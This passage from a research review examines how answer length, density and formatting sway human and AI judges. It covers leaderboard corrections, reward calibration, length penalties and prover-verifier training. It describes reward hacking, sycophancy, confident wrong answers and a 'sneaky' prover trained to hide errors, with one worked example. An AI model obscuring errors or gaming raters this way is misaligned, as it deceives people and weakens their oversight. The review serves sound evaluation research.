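The study also contains a possible example of an answer obscuring its most important point. A traveller wanted to see the cherry blossom in Japan but could go only in mid-May. LeChat suggested three cherry blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom has usually finished by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported irrelevant information of this kind. They may have missed the problem, or noticed it and still liked the suggestions. Wu and Aji's evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above short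 ones, and it is also unclear whether they noticed the errors.

In the third round, the researchers asked about a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly said so, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the same field. The researchers considered this list speculative and misleading, but none of the evaluators objected to it. This doesn't show that length hid the problem, because the researchers didn't vary the length of any answer without changing its content.

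All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and they often disagreed or confused one criterion with another. They also gave low marks to some answers with correct information and credible references. The study is more useful for suggesting what raters respond to than for estimating how often length or references mislead them.

### Confusion in ordinary conversations

Records of ordinary conversations show how people respond to long answers, but not whether they missed an error. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) found 1,718 moments when a student using an AI tutor on a university course was still confused after an explanation. They compared the length of the tutor's next reply with what the student then wrote.

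Students showed less understanding and more confusion after longer replies. After the shortest quarter of replies, 16% of students seemed to understand and 21% were still confused. After the longest quarter, 6% seemed to understand and 30% were still confused. The odds of understanding were about twice as high after replies that contained an analogy, comparison or example, even after controlling for length.

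This doesn't show that length caused the confusion, because a harder problem can make the tutor write more and also leave the student confused. The measure of understanding is loose, since it counts students as having understood if they changed the subject without saying they were still confused. Some of them may have given up.

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) found that people showed one sign of difficulty, repeating or rephrasing an earlier question, less often when answers were longer. This held for both money and health in more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. The odds of repetition fell by about 0.3% for each additional word, or about a quarter over 100 words.

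This could mean that longer answers left people with less to ask. But if people who get long answers ask fewer questions overall, they have fewer chances to repeat one, and the authors' models didn't adjust for the number of turns.

The paper also looks for users who said that they hadn't understood an answer. In the conversations about money, longer answers were associated with fewer requests for clarification when density (the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words) was low, but with more when it was high. This pattern didn't appear in the conversations about health, so it may not be general. Still, it suggests that a limit on length alone could miss the answers that people find hardest, especially if models respond to the limit by writing more densely.

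Both studies measure confusion that people notice and mention, but obfuscation works best on readers who don't know they have missed anything. In the laboratory game, many players trusted sums they had got wrong. A reader who similarly trusts a wrong answer has no reason to ask for clarification, so an answer that hides its error well would look like a success in these data.

### The missing experiment

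Steyvers and colleagues varied length while keeping the answer the same, but their participants could rarely find errors at any length. Wen and colleagues used evaluators who could often find errors, but compared outputs that differed in much more than complexity. A better test would give readers who can find such errors the same error in versions that differ only in length or density.

Researchers could start with short answers to questions the raters understand, half of them right and half containing one known error. They would then write three more versions of each answer, one padded with true but unnecessary text, one with useful working added, and a denser one that made the same claims in fewer words. Each rater would see only one version of a given answer, have a fixed time to check it, and report how likely it was to be right. A lower AUC for the padded versions would mean padding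 was hiding errors.

Varying the time limit would show whether dilution was responsible. If so, a rater with time to check all 1,200 words should catch as many errors in the long answer as in the short one. If she still missed more in the long answer, she might be losing track of the argument or trusting the answer because it looked thorough. Moving the error from the first line to the middle would help separate these possibilities.

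Such an experiment would need to be much larger than Friedman and colleagues', which collected 360 judgements. Researchers would need about 2,500 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in discrimination between two lengths. In practice they would need more, because judgements by the same person or about the same answer aren't independent.

A smaller experiment could reuse the trained model's wrong programs that Wen and colleagues collected. Researchers could rewrite them in a tidy style, keep every mistake, and give both versions to new evaluators. If the evaluators caught more mistakes in the tidy versions, complexity had been hiding them. If not, the main problem was probably that the programs passed the evaluators' simple tests.

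To find out whether training favours complexity because complexity hides errors, researchers would also have to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. They could give one group of raters a few minutes per answer and another group as long as they needed, then train a separate copy of the model on each group's choices. If training does favour complexity for that reason, the copy trained on the hurried choices should end up giving more complex wrong answers than the other copy.

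## How does length-controlled evaluation work?

Length-controlled evaluation estimates which of two answers would have won if both had been equally long. Analysts make this estimate statistically, from comparisons that judges have already made between answers of unequal length. They use this method because researchers can't rewrite every answer at several lengths and hire people to judge each version whenever a new model comes out.

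Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of comparisons when A's answer is much longer, in 60% when it is a little longer, and in 52% when the two are about equally long. Analysts want the 52% figure, but few pairs of real answers are equally long, and those few may come from unusual questions. Analysts therefore fit an equation to all the comparisons and use its prediction for a length difference of zero.

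### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares other models' answers with its own baseline answers. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not adjust for length, because people in their data had shown similar biases. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit those biases to raise their models' scores.

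The correction splits each verdict into three parts:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = \underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}$$

The left side is the log-odds of a win, which is 0 when the win probability is 50% and positive when it is higher. The first term is the general difference in strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$, which is the same for every request.

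In the second term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The function tanh flattens large differences, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two counts as only 0.96. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.

The third term accounts for the difficulty of the request. The baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example, so a model that loses to it on a coding request isn't necessarily weak overall. Here $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of request $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values describe how much that difficulty affects each model. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

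Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each request once, using all the models together. They then fit the remaining numbers separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. Finally, they set the length term to zero, calculate the probability of a win on each request from the two remaining terms, and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate. It still behaves like a win rate in that a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 30% into 70%.

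### One sentence of instructions

To see whether developers could still game the score, Dubois and colleagues told models either to answer with as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary. The table shows the win rates for three of them, in percent:

| | Concise | Concise, controlled | Standard | Standard, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
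|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Without the correction, changing a single sentence of instructions moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. With the correction, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 2.1, when asked for detail, originally had a win rate of 24.4%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 GPT-4 with standard instructions, but the two were level after the correction.

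After the correction, Claude 2.1 still gained five points when instructed to give more detail, and GPT-4 Turbo still lost eight when instructed to be concise. The correction may have been too weak, or the detailed answers may really have been better and the concise ones worse.

Length control also moved the June 2023 GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard. The models that fell furthest were mostly open ones whose developers had used RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider these drops consistent with those models having exploited AlpacaEval's preference for length.

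With length control, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Removing the AI judge's preference for length probably brought its ranking closer to human votes because that preference was stronger than the voters' own, as Zhang and colleagues' figures on winning answers suggest. The Arena ranking used in this test was not corrected for length, so the 0.98 measures agreement with visitors' votes, including any length bias in them.

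A developer could also try to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. An equation fitted to these answers attributes the losses to shortness, since the full-length answers all did well, and so predicts that the model would do well if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, and a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. Adding a small penalty for large values of $\phi_m$ made the equation attribute failures to the model before length, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

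They compared their method with two simpler ones. One divides the win rate by a function of the difference in length. The other calculates separate win rates for cases where the model's answer was longer and cases where it was shorter, then averages the two. Both were easier to game with instructions about length, and the second was very vulnerable to the cutting trick, which raised the win rate by 40.8 points.

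Researchers still test models on AlpacaEval, as Li and colleagues did in 2026. A much better-known leaderboard now applies the same kind of correction to human votes.

### Style control at Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a ranking that controls for length, headings, bold type and lists. Arena, as the site is now called, measures the difference in length as a share of the total:

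$$z = \frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for little between answers of 520 and 500 tokens ($z = 0.02$) and for much more between answers of 40 and 20 ($z = 0.33$). Arena adds this number and similar ones for the three kinds of formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A-\beta_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{headings}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{lists}}$$

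The method estimates the models' scores ($\beta$) and the style coefficients ($\gamma$) together. It can separate the two because the same models are compared many times with different gaps in length and formatting. A model's score stays the same in all its comparisons, so the style coefficients can account for how results shift as those gaps change. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

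In an invented example, model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A's answers have 600 tokens and B's have 200, so the length feature is 400/800, or 0.5. If the length coefficient is also 0.5, length contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to A's log-odds. Subtracting that leaves 0.155, which is a win rate of about 54%. With a coefficient of 1, length would contribute 0.5, and removing it would lower A's win rate to about 48%, putting B ahead.

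Leaderboards usually report points instead of log-odds. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models in the same way, uses a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The deduction of 0.25 equals about 43 points on that scale.

In the first results, Arena found that length was the dominant style factor and formatting had much smaller effects. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, found the style coefficients fairly stable in 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025.

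Style control usually changes the overall order of a leaderboard very little. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of 137,113 comparisons on the French site Compar:IA, found a correlation of 0.985 between models' ratings before and after controlling for formatting. Still, the change in rating was statistically significant for 87 of the 116 models. Among the formatting features, bold type had the strongest association with votes. An increase of one standard deviation in its use was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, which is the difference between a 50% chance and a 54% chance.

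### Tone, emojis and the current default

In April 2025, Arena tested sentiment control, which added the number of emojis and each model's tone to its list of features. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new controls, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

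Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, as in "Roast me", and favoring models that provide it. In those cases the harsh tone is part of a good answer, so treating it as mere style would be a mistake.

Arena's main leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. *RSI Arena* follows Arena's method with the original four features and leaves out emojis and tone. Arena also publishes rankings without style control. LMArena publishes the code in *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can recalculate a ranking from the votes the site releases.

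Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

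### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had adapted to please voters ranked second on the leaderboard. The Decoder (2025) reported that it fell to fifth with style control on. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then tested the version that Meta had released to the public, which ranked 32nd.

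Style control therefore moved the experimental version in the expected direction, but only by three places. If its only advantages over the released version had been length, headings, bold type and lists, the correction should have brought the two much closer. Part of the remaining gap may have come from tone and emojis, since the experimental version also dropped under sentiment control. The two versions' answers may also have differed in quality. The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat because, as The Decoder points out, many models' scores were very close.

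### Scale's Showdown

The data company Scale AI runs a leaderboard called Showdown, based on choices people make in its own chat application. During ordinary conversations, the application sometimes prompts users to choose between a reply from their current model and one from another. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the two sides of the screen are otherwise equivalent, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

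These percentages mix length with everything else that distinguishes wordy models from terse ones. Showdown's ranking therefore controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. The table shows some models' ranks with each control alone and with all three:

| | No control | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
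| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Models share a rank when the data can't separate them. The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned unformatted text, so it gained four places when Scale controlled for formatting alone.

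Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought. But models that reason before answering are slower, and Scale found that this reasoning helped on difficult requests. Controlling for loading time may therefore remove credit that "thinking" models earned with better answers, and controlling for length carries the same risk.

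### What the method assumes

A length-controlled win rate is useful only if answers should be compared at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues describe as a simplifying assumption. Users receive answers at whatever length the model produces. If they need the extra detail, the length-controlled win rate is an estimate for answers they wouldn't want.

The equation must also predict well at lengths that a model may rarely produce. Suppose a model's answers are always about 500 words longer than the baseline's, give or take 50. The length feature in the AlpacaEval equation is then almost exactly 1 on every request, so we can't tell from the data whether the model wins because it is better or because it is wordier. The penalty on $\phi_m$ keeps that coefficient small, so most of the model's advantage is attributed to quality and the correction removes very little. Arena avoids this problem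 by using one length coefficient for all models, estimated from all the votes, but this assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whichever models wrote the answers and whatever the question was.

Arena's method also gives each model a single score, meant to predict its results against every opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, probably because voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. This hardly changes the leaderboard order, but it makes the predicted win rate least reliable when a developer compares a new version with the old one.

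The most serious difficulty is that nobody assigned the lengths at random. Arena warns that its analysis is observational and that there may still be unobserved confounders, which affect both an answer's length and its chance of winning. Its example is a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and better. The length coefficient then includes some of the reward for quality.

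In the example of the 600-token and 200-token answers, suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 coefficient comes from longer answers being better, and only 0.2 from voters liking length for its own sake. The right deduction would then be 0.1, leaving model A with a win rate of about 58%. The full deduction leaves it with 54%, which penalises it for being more helpful.

The correction can also be too small. If models write more when they are unsure, as Zhang, Das and Zhang found with short factual questions, their longer answers will be wrong more often and lose votes for that reason. The coefficient will then underestimate how much voters like length itself.

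Arena said it hoped to run randomised trials. For example, a site could randomly instruct the same model to give a long or a short answer, so that length no longer depended on the question or the model's confidence. The instruction could still change the answer's content as well as its length, as may have happened when Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise. To isolate the effect of length, someone would also have to check that both versions contained the same claims.

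## Can length control detect or remove obfuscation?

A length-controlled win rate estimates which answer raters would prefer at equal length, not whether that preference would be correct. If a wrong answer wins because its reasoning is too dense to follow, it still wins at equal length, so the correction doesn't lower its score.

The table shows four invented comparisons. In the first three, the first answer is longer by the same amount, and length control subtracts 0.62 from its log-odds of winning. The last column shows how often raters would choose the first answer if they overlooked nothing.

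| First answer | Second answer | Raters choose the first | After length control | If raters overlooked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, padded | Right, plain | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Right, gives the deadline for an appeal | Right, leaves the deadline out | 75% | 62% | 75% |
| Wrong, padding hides the error | Right, plain | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| Wrong, dense, no longer than its rival | Right, plain | 60% | 60% | 5% |

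The correction works perfectly in the first row, where length only pleased the raters. In the second, it removes credit that the answer earned with a useful detail. In the third, it lowers the wrong answer's score, but far too little, because the raters missed the error. In the fourth, it has no effect. Someone who saw only the corrected figures of 62% and 60% couldn't tell that one belongs to the better answer and the other to a wrong one.

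Reward models sometimes behave as in the fourth row. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that Li and colleagues used when their model's answers doubled in length. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length, then compared the reward model's scores with the verdicts of a strong AI judge. Of the 17 features they tested, 10 raised the score despite a negative verdict from the judge. These included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A length correction can't lower the score of an invented quotation that adds no length.

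### Correcting a ranking and correcting a reward

A bad length correction does less harm on a leaderboard than in training. The answers on a leaderboard already exist, so a mistake only changes some models' rankings. In training, the corrected score determines what the model learns to write, and the model can learn some other way of raising it.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried the same correction in both roles. They treat a reward model's score as a sum:

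$$\text{score} = \text{underlying quality} + \text{bias}(\text{length})$$

The method estimates the bias at 300 words by taking a local average of the scores of answers about that long, giving most weight to the nearest lengths. It then subtracts that average from the score of each 300-word answer. Suppose 300-word answers score 2.0 on average and 100-word answers score 1.2. If a 300-word answer scores 2.5 and a 100-word answer to the same question scores 1.9, their calibrated scores are 0.5 and 0.7, so the shorter one wins. The method needs no retraining and takes 30 seconds for 300,000 answers.

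Length control assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Where they are better, it subtracts the difference in quality along with the bias. For such cases, Huang and colleagues offer an adjustable constant for subtracting only part of the trend of scores with length, but someone then has to decide how much of that trend is bias.

The calibration raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval and an early-2024 Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.93 to 0.97, as much as Dubois and colleagues' regression did. On RewardBench, a fixed set of answer pairs, it made 33 reward models about 3 points more accurate on average at picking the better answer.

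To test it in training, Huang and colleagues had a reward model score five answers to each of about 60,000 requests. They trained language models with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The table shows the results with one reward model, and a second gave a similar pattern:

| | Length-controlled win rate | Characters per answer | Average on eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
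| Llama-3-8B before this training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Trained on original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Trained on calibrated scores | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B before this training | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Trained on original scores | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| Trained on calibrated scores | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

With calibrated scores, the models wrote much shorter answers, the judge preferred them, and the models' performance fell less on tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning. Much of the length that ordinary training added was evidently unnecessary. It is unclear whether that length hid errors, because nobody tested how well people could find the mistakes in either set of answers.

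### A length penalty and more confident mistakes

Length correction had a worse result in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Its researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on general requests, using GRPO and the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted a penalty from each score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

With $\lambda$ set to 8, each additional 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points on the reward model's scale. The researchers trained four copies of the model at each of three settings, then tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 open trivia questions. For each trivia question, the model gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

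| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers to general requests (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Open-question accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

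The penalty shortened answers, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But with the strongest penalty, the model got far more open questions wrong while its stated confidence rose. That confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with it. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the difference.

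The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another feature. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and already receives lower scores from reward models. A model can still increase its reward by sounding certain when writing more no longer helps. They didn't check whether the reward model's scores drove the rise in confidence.

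The exchange could be bad for raters. The paper cites Hosking and colleagues, who found that people detect fewer factual errors in more assertive text. The AUC also fell, which means that stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A rater may miss a short, confident mistake even though it isn't obfuscation in the economists' sense, which requires complexity.

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers examined 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

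This single experiment used a small model, one reward model and one set of requests, and an AI judge graded the open answers. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell, and the experiment doesn't fully explain why. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

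That penalty was also harsher than needed to undo training's effect on length. It cut answers to 170 tokens, well below the 192 the model wrote at the start. The milder penalty brought length back to roughly its starting point, and accuracy then fell to 0.52, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Huang and colleagues also tried a simple length penalty. In all four of their combinations of language model and reward model, it produced shorter answers, higher win rates and better results on the other tests than uncorrected scores did. The main danger may therefore be penalising length too heavily.

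### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter

Developers often test a length correction on a fixed set of answers, checking that the corrected scores no longer correlate with length and still rank better answers higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such a test cannot always distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

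The proof imagines answers with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, all measured on comparable scales. The original score adds up the three, and the corrected score leaves length out. In the fixed set, the features are unrelated to each other. In the answers that the model itself tends to write, they may be correlated. If $\rho$ stands for those correlations and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model, the correction changes the trained model's average answer as follows:

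$$\Delta\,\text{confidence} = -\frac{\rho(\text{length, confidence})}{\beta} \qquad \Delta\,\text{quality} = -\frac{\rho(\text{length, quality})}{\beta}$$

Once training stops favouring length, features that tended to accompany it become less common and features that it crowded out become more common. The table works through four cases with $\beta = 1$. The correlations differ slightly from the paper's, so that confidence rises as it did in the experiment:

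| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The fixed answers, their true quality, the original scores and the corrected scores are identical in all four cases, so any test that uses only those will give the same result in each. Adding more fixed answers doesn't help, because the cases differ only in the model that developers are about to train.

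The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. In an experiment the paper cites, reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results of training on their scores, and 0.75 with the results of using them to pick the best of several answers. The paper also defines substitution broadly, to include any change in another irrelevant feature, so a fall in unjustified confidence would qualify as well as a rise.

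Length-controlled AlpacaEval falls outside the theorem because its judge compares answers that the trained model has written. It could therefore reveal the loss of quality in the last two rows, if the judge noticed it. But AlpacaEval doesn't report changes in confidence or any other feature, so it can't distinguish the first row from the second or the third from the fourth. If the judge favors confident answers, harmful substitution could look like an improvement. The score also still varies with length, as it did in Dubois and colleagues' own tests. Yuan and colleagues, whom the paper cites, got scores from 23% to 29% for one model by changing the answer length they asked for.

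A second theorem shows that it would be enough to measure the trained model's own answers with and without the correction, for true quality and for every irrelevant feature that might have changed. The paper recommends at least tracking length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model. This can rule out substitution only among the features tracked. They don't include how hard an error is to find, which a program can't count in the text as it counts words, because it depends on the reader.

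### Calibration across questions and within them

The researchers also re-tested Huang and colleagues' calibration. They generated 64 answers to each question with a small language model and used five reward models to select the best, with and without the calibration.

Across all AlpacaEval questions together, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But the reward model chooses between answers to the same question, and within questions the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

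For example, suppose a reward model gives essays of around 500 words an average score of 3 and factual answers of around 50 words an average score of 1, but length doesn't affect its scores for answers to the same question. Across all answers, scores then rise by 2 points per 450 words. Subtracting this trend takes 0.44 points more from a 550-word essay than from a 450-word one, which creates a preference for shorter essays where none existed.

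| Reward model | Correlation within questions, before | After | Win rate against uncalibrated choices | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

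All three Skywork models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The effect on the chosen answers was mostly small. The clearest damage was AllenAI's loss of 3.6 points in maths.

The test used the calibration at full strength without adjusting it to each reward model. The researchers also tested the correction to reward models' internal representations from *One Bias After Another*, a paper some of them co-wrote. That method improved win rates for four of the five reward models but did worse than the calibration for AllenAI's, with a win rate of 46.2%.

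Huang and colleagues' training pairs also came from answers to the same question, and there the calibration helped. They had chosen reward models with a strong length bias and found that the calibration helps such models most. Four of the five models in the re-test were newer and had little length bias to remove, so subtracting the whole trend could easily overcorrect.

### Thirty published corrections

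*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 works on correcting reward biases and found that none reports enough to show that a bias was removed rather than shifted elsewhere. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the survey's own re-test. Twelve more report better answers after the correction but don't measure side effects systematically. The other thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers.

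Failing to meet this standard is not evidence of harm, and some of the twelve have good results. In one of Shen and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the corrected model's answers about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and AI judges also preferred them. The corrected model's answers were shorter in all six set-ups. Zhao and colleagues' correction produced shorter answers and higher length-controlled win rates in all seven of their set-ups, and scores on two further tests rose. Li and colleagues' method held length steady while judged quality rose, which also counts against the idea that shorter answers must be worse.

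Bu and colleagues got different results from blunt and selective corrections for length. When they balanced the preference data so that length no longer predicted the winner, the trained model's answers shrank from 198 tokens before training to 125. An AI judge preferred them in 25% of comparisons and the rival answers in 45%. Their adaptive reward model, which still rewards length on questions that seem to need it, shortened answers less, to 228 tokens from the 261 produced by ordinary training. The judge preferred these shorter answers by 37% to 28%.

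Most of this evidence consists of judges' preferences. It supports the claim that developers can shorten answers considerably without making them less popular, but popularity is a poor test for well-hidden errors because they don't reduce it.

### Planting errors

A discrimination test with planted errors would show more directly whether a length correction makes mistakes easier to find. The developer would take correct answers from a model trained with the correction and a model trained without it, plant one error in each of half the answers from each model, and give raters the same time limit for every answer.

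Suppose raters catch 50% of the errors in ordinary 600-word answers, and the corrected model writes 300-word answers. Suppose also that raters wrongly reject the same share of right answers in both sets. If they catch 70% of the errors in the shorter answers, the correction has made errors easier to find. If they still catch 50%, the extra length probably pleased raters without hiding much. If they catch only 35%, the model may have fit the same reasoning into half the space, making errors harder to find because the text is denser. Persson's landlord similarly responded to a rule about presentation by increasing the number of fees. A length-controlled win rate could be equally high in all three cases.

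The developer would have to vary length and density separately to find out whether density was responsible. The planted errors should also all be of the same kind, since a wrong date is easier to check than a faulty inference.

Planting a realistic error is harder than it sounds, because the error has to carry through to the final answer. If someone changes only one number in the middle of a calculation, the later steps no longer follow, and raters can spot the contradiction without finding the original mistake.

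In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI that writes errors of this kind. In one of its solutions, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pay 100 dollars instead of 75. Every other step is correct and carefully explained.

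### Training for answers that a weaker checker can verify

That model was a by-product of an attempt to make correct answers easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a language model to solve school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. As in Li and colleagues' maths training, the reward did not depend on a rater whom the model could mislead.

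The researchers then added a verifier, a much smaller model that estimates whether a solution is right. They call solutions checkable if two conditions hold. Completeness means the model's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those that a similar model writes to fool it.

Training alternates between the two models. First the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Then the larger model, the prover, trains against it in two roles. It earns a reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. In either role, a solution that scores no higher than its group's average gets a penalty of −1. In the next round, a fresh copy of the verifier trains on both the old and new solutions.

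A length penalty works only on a feature that somebody has named in advance. Prover-verifier training doesn't require anyone to decide whether padding, density or a confident tone is the problem. If any of them helps the sneaky prover get a wrong solution past the verifier, the verifier's next round of training includes examples of it, which makes the trick less useful.

In the main test with people, 75 raters judged balanced sets of right and wrong solutions, again with 45 seconds each. The analysis excluded four raters who did no better than chance and used 15,983 judgments. As the model's training progressed, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. Because the sets were balanced, approving more solutions couldn't alone have produced this result, so people must have become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. By the end, the solutions were as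 easy to judge as those of the original model, which had solved fewer problems.

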